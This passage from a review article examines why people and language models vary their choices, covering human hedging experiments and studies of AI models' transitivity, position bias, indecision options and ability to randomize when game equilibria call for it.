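Some of the mixing was therefore a mistake that people could learn to avoid. The rest is hard to explain as a preference for particular odds. Suppose a student is offered two bets, with an 80 and a 20 percent chance of $25, and mixes them to get an overall chance of 60 percent. If the student likes 60 percent best, they should choose it again when the bets offer 75 and 25 percent, since they can still get it by mixing. Students broke this rule in 82 percent of the comparisons that could test it. Agranov and colleagues find that a liking for variety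 for its own sake fits the choices better, though they admit that this doesn't explain why people like variety.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Agranov and Ortoleva's overview describes a study by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker of German university admissions. Applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, knowing that only one would count, and 14 percent submitted rankings that disagreed with each other even though they had no strategic reason to.

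### Explaining Raiffa's hedge

People have a clearer reason to randomize when doing so hedges against unknown probabilities. In the urn experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, Raiffa's coin flip between green and yellow is slightly more likely to win than a bet on white. Each participant made one choice, and only some could choose the coin flip directly. The rest had to choose a colour.

Before choosing, some participants watched short videos that pointed out facts about the coin without recommending anything. One explained Raiffa's argument for flipping the coin. The other explained that the chance of winning is unknown again once the coin has landed.

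| Options and videos | White | Green or yellow | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours only, no video | 45% | 55% | – |
| Colours only, both videos | 58% | 42% | – |
| Coin available, no video | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Coin available, first video | 29% | 4% | 67% |
| Coin available, both videos | 23% | 21% | 55% |

Only about a quarter of participants took the coin flip before seeing a video, but more than half did after seeing both. Many apparently didn't understand the hedge at first, so not using a hedge doesn't show that a person wouldn't want one. After both videos, participants chose white far more often when the coin was unavailable. Ambiguity aversion predicts this, because white is a reasonable cautious choice only when the safer coin flip is unavailable. The changes within each group are less certain. Chance could plausibly explain the rise in white choices from 45 to 58 percent without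 the coin, and the fall from 37 to 23 percent with it is borderline significant (p = 0.057). The experiment shows a demand for hedging, but because each person chose only once, it doesn't show why people vary repeated answers.

### Offering people their own mixtures

A person who creates a mixture because they like it best should choose it again when it is offered as an option. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) used this idea to separate the motives for mixing among 900 people recruited online. Suppose a participant puts 70% of the weight on lottery A and 30% on lottery B. Adeney later offers a choice between A and that mixture, and lets the participant mix again. Someone who strictly prefers the mixture should now put all the weight on it. Someone with a noisy preference for A over B should put more than half the weight on A, because A is also better than a mixture that contains some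 of B.

In the main version, about half of the first answers were real mixtures. Of the cases Adeney could test, 15 percent fitted a strict preference for the mixture and 76 percent fitted noisy choice. The 76 percent is limited evidence for noisy choice, because that prediction covers so many possible answers that 68.5 percent of cases would have fitted it if participants had set their second mixture at random. The 15 percent is stronger evidence against strict preference, because random answers would have produced 18 percent. Participants might not have recognized their own mixtures, but results were similar in a version that told them one option would be a lottery from the first part.

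Adeney also tried to detect people with no settled preference by letting participants skip a question and accept a mixture that the computer had picked at random. Participants skipped only 9 percent of the questions in the first part, though someone without a preference might still rather answer than skip.

These results count against theories in which people want the particular odds that a mixture gives them. They don't rule out that people like variety for its own sake. An agent that benefits from spreading its choices, like the one Fudenberg and colleagues describe, would also put more than half the weight on A in the second part, so Adeney's test would classify its purposeful spreading as noise.

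### Which design features carry over to language models

An evaluator can easily tell a language model that questions will repeat, withhold results and vary how close the options are in value. Payment is harder to reproduce. Real money gave the human subjects a reason to take each answer seriously, and paying for one random round removed the reason to build a portfolio across rounds. A prompt can state the same payment rule, but the model receives nothing, so a fee for flipping a coin is informative only if the model's other choices show that it avoids such costs.

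Memory is easier to control in models than in people. Researchers who scatter repeated questions through an experiment can't ensure that subjects won't recognize them, and in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' third experiment 90 percent noticed the repetitions. An evaluator can control whether a model sees its earlier answers by repeating the question in a single conversation or in separate ones. The evaluator can also combine conditions that are hard to combine in people, for example by telling a model that it will face the same question many times while hiding its other answers.

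Giving different answers to a question known to be repeated is weaker evidence of deliberate randomization in models than in people. Agranov and Ortoleva assume that whatever is random in a person stays fixed for a few seconds. That assumption is doubtful for models, because token sampling normally adds fresh randomness to every answer, so two answers in a row can differ even if the variation serves no purpose. The check for pleasing the experimenter doesn't transfer well either. A model trained to follow instructions may stop varying its answers because the prompt asks it to, whatever caused the variation.

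## What pairwise-choice tests of language models have found

Early tests suggested that language models' choices rarely form cycles. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) found in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models generally satisfied transitivity, and that only the versions trained to chat or follow instructions violated it. Cycles are more common when models judge long written answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) compared models' choices among three answers to the same question. GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle 4.7 percent of the time, Llama 4's 12.2 percent and Gemini 2.5's 15.3 percent. Coin flips would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time.

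Counting cycles doesn't show what causes them. Two studies from late 2026 tested particular explanations and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings rarely fits models' moral choices, while Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture often predicts models' choices better than a single ranking does.

### Choosing the worse of two wrongs

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The most severe group of acts included a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care), a man blocking his wife from leaving home (liberty), and the US ambassador joking in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

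Each group of seven acts forms 21 pairs. With six groups and two presentation orders, each of the five models produced 12 sets of 21 probabilities, for a total of 60 sets. The probabilities are exact because the researchers read them from the first token.

They checked each set against three conditions. The first requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time in every pair. The second requires it to follow the ranking at least 90 percent of the time, and the third requires some mixture of rankings to reproduce all 21 probabilities. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed.

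| Model | One ranking | Near-certain ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Only 0.24 percent of the possible patterns of 21 majority choices fit a single ranking, so chance would produce far fewer than the 36 sets that did. All 13 sets that fit a mixture also fit a single ranking.

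Fewer sets fit a mixture because the three-option limit also restricts how the probabilities can vary from pair to pair. Suppose a model picks A over B with probability 0.99, B over C with 0.99 and A over C with 0.95. It almost always chooses according to the ranking ABC, but it picks C over A with probability 0.05, so the three-option sum is 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.05 = 2.03, just above the limit of 2.

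An evaluator who sampled 100 answers per pair could not detect this failure, because the excess of 0.03 is about as large as the standard error. Exact probabilities therefore make the test stricter for models than for people, whose choice probabilities researchers can only estimate from repeated answers. Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individual people, but such estimates can miss small failures.

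### When the ranking depends on the order

Swapping the order of the two acts in a pair should not affect which one is worse, but it changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three of its six groups of acts and DeepSeek for one, while the other three models never did.

Swapping the order of the options almost reversed some rankings. In the most severe group, Grok first ranked the man who blocks his wife from leaving home as the worst and the ambassador's jokes as the least bad. After the swap, the two traded places. Only one of the 21 pairs kept its order, so in the other 20 Grok must have favoured the same position, first or second, both times.

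Only one of Grok's rankings, the one with the jokes at the top, met the near-certain condition, and it also passed the mixture test. A model's choices can therefore be decisive and perfectly transitive without reflecting a stable judgment about which act is worse.

### How averaging can create a ranking

Evaluators often average over orders and sets of questions to remove such effects. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, every model except Llama 4 passed both the one-ranking test and the mixture test. All four averaged rankings put violations of physical care first and violations of loyalty last, as most people do. Gemini's averages fit a mixture even though none of its 12 separate sets did.

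For example, suppose that in eight of a model's 12 sets, it picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.99 and A over C with probability 0.9. In the other four, it makes the opposite choices with the same probabilities. The three-option sum is 2.08 in the first eight and 0.92 in the other four, so all 12 sets fall outside the range of 1 to 2 that a mixture allows. But the averages across all 12 are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.63, which give a sum of 1.69 and a clear ranking of ABC.

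If sets of choice probabilities each fit a mixture, their average does too, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. But sets that each fit a single ranking can have an average that fits none. In an example from the paper, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a ranking, but the averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

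Wasson and colleagues write that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones, which is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok but not of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave in both orders for the fourth group of acts, so its average is not purely an artefact.

Averaging the two orders of the same pair is easier to defend, because it cancels a constant preference for one position. The averages in this study also combined six groups of acts, so it is unclear how much each kind of averaging contributed to the apparent ranking.

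### Estimating the number of rankings

Chawla and colleagues instead sampled complete answers from seven open-weight models, several times per question. The models trained to reason did so before answering. The researchers used four tasks with 50 items each and asked about every pair of items:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, using cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars
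- which of two US cities has the larger population
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

They asked each question in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

The researchers first tested whether independent noise around one ranking could explain the answers. They compared how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity with how far simulated choices did. In nearly every combination of model and task, noise could not explain the answers. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

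The result held when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts did not cause it. The size of the effect varied. The average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine cases, but by 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations.

Rejecting independent noise does not show that a model has several rankings, or even that its preferences are cyclic. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, note that choices which don't fit a single scale are likely to be intransitive, but not necessarily so. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that allows up to five rankings:

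probability of A over B = sum over rankings of weight × [α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))]

Each ranking's weight is the probability that the model draws it. Each ranking also has its own score for every item and its own α, the probability that the model flips a fair coin instead of following the scores. Suppose a model draws one ranking with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. The first scores A two points above B, the second scores A two points below B, and α is 0.2 in both. The model then picks A with probability 0.80 under the first ranking and 0.20 under the second, or 0.56 overall.

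The coin-flip term can't explain the earlier failures by itself. It pulls every probability towards one half by the same proportion, so one ranking with coin flips still satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. A model that flips a coin only on pairs that are hard for it could violate that condition. The formula can't represent this because α is the same for every pair, so the fit might add a ranking to compensate.

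The researchers summarize the weights as an effective number of rankings. Two equally likely rankings count as 2, while two rankings with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.4.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
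| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

An asterisk marks an estimate that is less reliable because the fitting procedure did not converge properly. The highest figures are also uncertain, because the method allowed at most five rankings and, in simulations, recovered up to four well but was less accurate with five.

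To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the models' choices on them. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine cases and half-lives. It gave little or no advantage on jokes and city populations. They attribute this to most models having close to one ranking on those two tasks, but this explanation does not match their own estimates, which include 4.9 rankings of cities for OLMo 3 and 3.1 rankings of jokes for Gemma 4.

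### Cities and isotopes

In the Moral Machine task, different rankings could represent different values. When the researchers applied the same method to people's answers, they found three rankings. The ranking with the most weight (59 percent) favored protecting vulnerable people, such as children and pregnant women. Another (26 percent) favored protecting high-status people, such as doctors and executives.

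But conflicting values can't explain why a model would give several different rankings of cities by population. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 placed it 41st in its main ranking and third in two others with a combined weight of 41 percent. Qwen 2.5 was similarly inconsistent about Louisville. Differences of opinion can't explain the four or more rankings that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 gave for half-lives either, because each isotope has only one half-life.

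Chawla and colleagues call this pattern "structured confusion", meaning that a model repeatedly makes the same mistakes about the same items. They suggest that a model with partial knowledge may switch between several wrong rankings, while a model with no knowledge may settle on a single uninformative ranking. If so, the number of rankings a model uses is a poor measure of how coherent or well informed it is.

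OLMo 3's answers about half-lives violated strong stochastic transitivity nearly 8 percentage points more often than the simulations did, one of the largest gaps in the study. Yet the mixture model found only one ranking in them. Neither independent noise nor several rankings seems to explain those choices.

The factual tasks also make the moral results harder to interpret, because if confusion can produce several rankings of cities, it might produce several rankings of people too. Gemma 3's two rankings in the Moral Machine task match neither of the two main human rankings. In one of its rankings, the model protects pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller, which is hard to read as a coherent moral view.

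### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In both studies, independent noise around one ranking is not enough to explain the models' choices. That kind of noise always satisfies the mixture condition, so it is also ruled out for the 47 sets that failed Wasson and colleagues' mixture test. The 36 sets that fit "one ranking" passed a much looser test, which lets the amount of noise differ freely from pair to pair.

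Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the studies' different standards for a good explanation. Wasson and colleagues ask whether some mixture reproduces every probability exactly, while Chawla and colleagues ask whether a mixture predicts better than a single ranking. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95, no mixture passes the exact test, but one that gives 0.98, 0.98 and 0.96 is off by only one percentage point on each pair and would still predict very well.

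A mixture model is also more flexible than a single ranking, so it could predict better even if the language models don't switch between rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise, in which the errors for different items move together, could produce the same data. They also don't check the rankings they infer against independent evidence, such as whether the language models' written reasoning appeals to different values.

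Pooling may also have raised the number of rankings that Chawla and colleagues estimated. They tested for independent noise within each wording and order, but estimated the number of rankings from all the wordings and orders together. A model that followed one ranking when a pair was shown in one order and a different ranking when the order was reversed could therefore appear to have two. Grok's reversed judgments about the ambassador show that order can have an effect this large, and Gemini's averages show that pooled data can fit a mixture when the separate sets do not. Fitting the mixture model to a single wording and order would show how many of the estimated rankings remain.

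The two studies also collected choices differently, and in Chawla and colleagues' study each new reasoning trace could have led a model to follow a different ranking. The studies had no models or tasks in common, so we can't tell how much this difference matters.

The evidence on whether reasoning makes models' choices more coherent is mixed. Andrews cites work by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning tokens came much closer to satisfying the conditions of expected utility theory. But when Buchanan and Foster let four small models reason before choosing between investments, the order of the options influenced the choices more. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of picking the first of two equally good portfolios rose from 54 to 93 percent.

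### Investments on a single scale

Investment choices fit a single ranking much better. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models pairs of portfolios, each described only by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. They read the scores of the answer tokens directly for the seven open-weight models and sampled repeated answers from most of the others. When one portfolio in a pair had both a higher return and lower risk, every model favoured it.

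The transitivity test used sets of three portfolios in which a model favoured A over B and B over C, and checked whether it also favoured A over C. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7 percent of the time. The other eleven models did so at least 95 percent of the time, and four of them did so every time. These figures include a correction that compares both orders of each pair. They cover only which option a model favours, so the test resembles Wasson and colleagues' one-ranking test rather than the stricter mixture test.

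The researchers then fitted a simple formula to each model's choices:

value = expected return − β × (expected return² + standard deviation²)

A higher β means the model avoids risk more strongly. All twelve models had a positive β. For the open-weight models, after correction for position, the formula explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the gap between the two token scores. A single scale of value therefore describes these choices well, perhaps because a portfolio has only two numbers to weigh.

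The extra return needed to offset added risk still depended on the prompt's wording. For a portfolio with a 10 percent return, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated β implies that about 3.5 extra percentage points of return would offset an increase in standard deviation from 10 to 20 percent. When the prompt gave the same figures in a compact list, the estimate was only about 0.05 points.

Position mattered most when the options were close in value. The researchers counted how often an open-weight model picked the same position after they swapped the portfolios' positions. It never did so in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It did so in 14 percent of comparisons where one had a higher return but more risk, and in 42 percent where the two had equal value according to the formula.

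Consistent rankings also don't guarantee consistent amounts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studied models' estimates of how much a described person would pay for things. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The researchers conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the models' answers to such questions.

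### Several rankings without a purpose

None of these studies changed how much a model would gain by varying its answers, so none could show that the variation was deliberate. A mixture of rankings describes a pattern in the choices, but that pattern could also come from partial knowledge, differences between reasoning traces or the order of the options.

In the city and isotope tasks, varying the answer could only make a model less accurate, as it does for the player who predicts the green and red lamp. Hedging does not explain the variation, because each question has a correct answer and the answers did not count toward a shared total that varying them could protect.

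Varied answers could more plausibly serve a purpose in the moral tasks, since a developer might want a model's answers to reflect the range of views among its users. Wasson and colleagues note that their mixture test could check whether a model holds several moral rankings. But the model should also use each ranking about as often as people hold it, as with physicians' opinions. In Chawla and colleagues' data, Gemma 4 followed only one ranking, which resembled the most common human one, and nothing in its choices corresponded to the 26 percent weight on protecting people of high status.

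Buchanan and Foster's study includes a more direct test, although they did not design it for this purpose. They added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than both of the original two. Like the decoy treatment described earlier, this addition should not affect a hedging agent's choices, but it changed every model's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds of about 17 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4.

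A change that large would lower the probability of a near-certain choice only from 99.9 percent to 98.5 percent, but it would turn an even split into 94 to 6. The models' choices were therefore least stable when two options were nearly tied, which is also when an evaluator is most likely to see varied answers and suspect hedging.

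## Indecision, forced choices and randomizing on request in language models

The order of the options matters most when two options are nearly tied, possibly because a model has no other way to express indifference when a prompt allows only "A" or "B". Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that some models use "always pick A" or "always pick B" as a substitute for "no preference". If so, a choice that reverses when the options swap places is not necessarily incoherent.

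### The same letter in both orders

The researchers drew pairs from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which outcome in each pair they would prefer, usually sampling each prompt ten times, and averaged the answers over both orders of presenting the pair.

When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o chose whichever option was listed first, answering "A" in both orders. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both. In a random sample of pairs on which the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o often leaned towards "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

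Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a single noisy scale of value to each model's choices. The scale predicted unseen choices much better when they averaged the model's answers across both orders of the options, so that always answering "A" counted as a 50/50 split. They call this strong evidence that the habit is a learned way of indicating neutrality.

But a plain bias towards one position would produce the same results. Suppose a model chooses according to

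probability of the first option = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of first − value of second + bias)))

and the bias is 3. If the model values the car 1 point above the money, it picks the car 98 percent of the time when the car comes first and 12 percent of the time when it comes second. A large enough difference in value outweighs the bias, as the $10,000 did. Averaging the two orders cancels most of the bias, so it should improve the fit whether or not "A" stands for indifference.

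Averaging can also make a real preference look like indifference. In this example the model picks the car 55 percent of the time on average, but without the bias it would pick the car 73 percent of the time.

Smaller changes in the sum, as in the sweetening test, would be more informative. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent at $3,000, it should take $3,200 over the car in both orders. If it keeps answering "A" for every sum from $2,000 to $6,000, exact indifference can't explain that, but a gap in its preferences or a position bias could. The published example jumps from $3,000 to sums about three times larger or smaller, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

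### Later evidence on order effects

Like Gemma 4, several newer models almost always took the first-listed action when the prizes in Foster's matching game were balanced. Qwen3.8 did so in 1,432 of 1,440 replies and Nemotron 3.5 in 1,438, while Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in at least 348 of 360. When one action carried a much larger prize, the models chose it in at least 95 percent of replies, wherever it appeared in the list. These results are consistent with the models using position as a tie-breaker, but a position bias that only matters near a tie would produce the same results.

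An option's label can affect a model's choice, as can its position. When Nemotron answered without reasoning, it had no overall preference for the first-listed action, but it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. Mazeika and colleagues' prompts always put option A first, so GPT-4o's habit could be a preference for the letter, the position or both.

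*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026), a study of moral and workplace dilemmas, gives more reason to doubt that a repeated letter means indifference. The researchers collected 40 answers per model to each of 18 dilemmas, swapping the letters for half of the answers. They called a model "position-locked" on a dilemma if its most common letter stayed the same after the swap.

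DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas when it had little room to reason, but on only 4 when the researchers enabled reasoning. They also scored how far each model's choices were from an even split, where 0 meant an even split on every dilemma and 1 meant always taking the same side. With reasoning enabled, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.06 to 0.63, and the model took sides on most of the dilemmas after having looked neutral on all of them.

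Indifference usually means judging two options equally good, which is different from having no view yet. DeepSeek may have had no view until it reasoned, just as a person may have none on a question before thinking about it. One could call that indifference, but only in a looser sense.

A model that chose by coin flip would count as locked on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas, because two sets of 20 fair tosses have the same majority about 34 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 when the researchers used it through a subscription app, which is unlikely to be chance, though chance could explain Claude Sonnet 5's count of 9. Opus's count fell to 7 through Anthropic's API and to 4 with reasoning enabled, so neither count suggests a lock.

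An option's position therefore often decides close choices, but there is little evidence that models use position to communicate indifference. If a model chose "A" to mean "no preference", it should choose an explicit "no preference" option on the same pairs when one is offered.

### Letting models say they cannot decide

Models sometimes refuse to choose even when a prompt allows only two answers. In Won and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8 did so in 74 of 720 replies through the direct interface. One explanation in its replies was that a single letter would distort a judgment that depends on the situation. Adding a general set of instructions for an AI agent eliminated the refusals, so whether this model expresses indecision depends partly on instructions that an evaluator may never see.

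*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and gave them an explicit alternative to picking one. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption or number of dependents. Each model judged the same 14 pairs 60 times at temperature 1, with its earlier answers in view.

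When the only options were the two patients, people chose against the majority 17.3 percent of the time. For the models in this comparison, the figure ranged from 0.24 percent for Llama 3.3 to 6.19 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Part of this gap exists because people differ from one another.

The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, whereas the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but still much less than people. The researchers also tried replacing the coin flip with each of four other statements:

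- both patients deserve the kidney
- neither patient deserves it
- the patients are too similar
- more information is needed

The wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash expressed indecision, but indecision remained rare.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was also the model most affected by order. Swapping the patients' positions changed its preferred patient in 5 of the 14 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its preference. Claude 3.5 Haiku's result fits the idea that order effects reflect indecision, but it would be stronger evidence if the model had flipped the coin on those same pairs.

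A model that randomizes deliberately can look perfectly consistent when the prompt includes a random option, because choosing that option is itself a definite answer. When each question came in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin flip every time for two pairs in which the patients differed only in how much they drank. It may have judged that drinking should not decide who gets a kidney.

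Training can make models choose the coin more often, though not necessarily in the right cases. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Before training, none of the models chose the coin. Afterwards they often did, but in more than 60 percent of those cases the person had made a definite choice. They also missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. This test may have been too strict, because the prompts described the patients but not the person deciding. Two people can react differently to the same pair of patients, and a model can't predict which of them will hesitate. The best trained model predicted people's decisions about as well as simple statistical methods fitted to the same data (66 percent compared with 64 to 67).

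Other studies have found much more indecision. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave these neutral answers 48 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. Models may be readier to abstain on questions about values in general than on a choice between two described patients, although the two studies also used different models. This explanation is likelier than models needing more context, because the kidney study also let them request more information and they rarely did.

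Offering a neutral option doesn't necessarily change the balance of a model's other answers. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that models used such an option, but that it rarely shifted their remaining preferences by more than 5 percentage points. If a model had been splitting its undecided cases evenly, removing many of them should have made its other choices noticeably more lopsided. For instance, if 100 answers were split 60/40 and 40 of them were coin flips, removing those 40 would leave about 40 to 20, or 67 percent for the favoured option. The small shifts suggest that models either abstained too rarely to affect the split or had already been leaning in the usual direction on the questions they skipped.

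### When the information leaves a preference open

A model can also fail to detect that a question has no determined answer. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B a description of a person's preferences and asked what followed from those preferences.

Suppose a person ranks apples first, then bananas, cherries and dates. They should prefer apples and cherries to bananas and dates, because apples rank above bananas and cherries rank above dates. But the ranking doesn't determine whether they would prefer apples and dates or bananas and cherries, because the first pair contains both the best fruit and the worst.

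The models almost always answered the first kind of question correctly. On the second kind, no model answered "undetermined" more than 20 percent of the time, and several never did. Otherwise they nearly always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when the alternative contained about 20 lower-ranked items. They rarely mentioned that they were assuming this rule. Claude and GPT-OSS-120B, the two models whose temperature the researchers could change, did not identify any of 60 such cases as undetermined at temperature 1 or 0, so sampling noise was not the cause.

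These questions are about another person's preferences, so they don't reveal whether the models have gaps in their own. But they show that a model can answer consistently even when information is missing. An evaluator who asked the fruit question 100 times could get the same answer every time and conclude that the preference was settled, although the model had filled the gap with a rule of its own.

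Adding "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped in some tasks and hurt in others. In one task, the models read a list of statements such as "the person prefers item 12 to item 40" and had to work out whether a chain of them connected two items. Claude never recognized an unconnected pair in the longest lists without the extra answer, but all four models recognized unconnected pairs almost every time with it. When a chain of nine statements did connect the items, however, adding the answer lowered Claude's accuracy from 100 to 33 percent. How often a model chooses an indecision option is therefore a poor measure of its indecision unless the evaluator also asks questions that have a clear answer.

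Forcing a model to answer doesn't necessarily turn its uncertainty into an even split between "yes" and "no". Hosseini and colleagues asked language models whether an item was among a person's top choices when a tie made this impossible to determine. GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63 percent of the time, while Gemini never did. When the question first asked for a list of the top choices and then allowed only "yes" or "no", almost all the uncertain answers became "yes".

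### Knowing the odds without following them

A model's attempt to randomize might fail. In *The Illusion of Randomness*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to work out the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose an action. Each model played 100 separate games at temperature 1. Every model correctly stated that each action should have a probability of one third, because a predictable player can be beaten.

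The researchers measured how far each model's choices were from equal thirds by adding up the amounts by which any action's share exceeded one third. The result is 0 for exact thirds and 0.667 for always choosing the same action. Over 100 games, a perfectly random player would average about 0.06 by chance.

| Model | Distance from equal thirds |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.107 |
| GPT-4o | 0.163 |
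| o1 | 0.203 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.397 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.637 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 0.667 |

GPT-4 Turbo's result is close enough to equal thirds that chance might explain some of the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose one action 97 times out of 100.

Guo and colleagues looked for the source of these habits. Word frequency is a poor explanation, because "paper" is the most common of the three words in large collections of text, yet most of the models chose rock too often. Replacing the words with meaningless strings of letters did not make the choices even. o1 then tended to choose the first option, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 favoured the middle one. Using larger models or different temperatures did not make the choices even either.

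But the prompt told the models to choose "an exact action" based on their reasoning and did not tell them to randomize. A model that expects its opponent to play each action a third of the time has no reason to prefer any action, so it could choose rock every time without contradicting itself. The experiment can't show whether the models tried to randomize and failed, or never tried.

### Supplying the randomness

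In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) separated a model's decision to randomize from its ability to do so. The test was a game in which each player had seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players secretly picked an unused horse, and the player with the faster horse won a point. Yang calculated that picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, though this isn't obvious from the rules. Before each choice, the program gave the model a randomly selected horse, which it could use or ignore.

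Five models played one another in matches of ten tournaments. One prompt told an ancient Chinese story about clever horse racing, another gave only the rules, and a third gave the rules and said that choosing at random was the equilibrium. Yang scored the evidence that each model was following the random picks suggested to it. In the first round, choosing the suggested horse multiplied the odds that the model was following the picks by 4.6, while choosing another horse multiplied them by 0.4.

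The two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, rarely followed the random picks under any prompt. Doubao kept playing its fastest horses early. The stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the picks more often when the prompt said that random choice was the equilibrium, especially against one another. Against weaker opponents, they stopped following the picks and exploited the opponents' predictable habits.

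This last result is better evidence of purpose than the response to the hint, which could be simple compliance. Randomizing has little value against an opponent who doesn't adapt, so a model that randomizes deliberately should stop when it faces one. But each pair of models played only ten tournaments. The score also doesn't show whether a model follows a fixed plan or ignores the suggested horse and makes its own random choice.

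Foster tested both abilities in the six newer models. One task had no opponent, and the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one quarter, and the other letter otherwise. When the models reasoned without a random-number tool, they almost always chose the more likely letter. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did.

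Reasoning can make models worse at matching stated probabilities. Qwen3.8 missed them by an average of 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately, but 18.4 when it reasoned first. A model that reasons has probably settled on the more likely letter before it writes the answer, so token sampling no longer varies the answer.

Giving the models a random-number tool almost eliminated the problem. The table compares their errors in this task with their behaviour in the matching game when they had the same tool. The game's tool-use figures cover the versions with one larger prize, where the equilibrium still required mixing.

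| Model | Average error without tool | Average error with tool | Used tool in game | Could an opponent profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 points | Nearly always | Not clearly |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 points | 2.7 points | 85% | Not clearly |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 18.7 points | 1.0 points | 94% | Yes |
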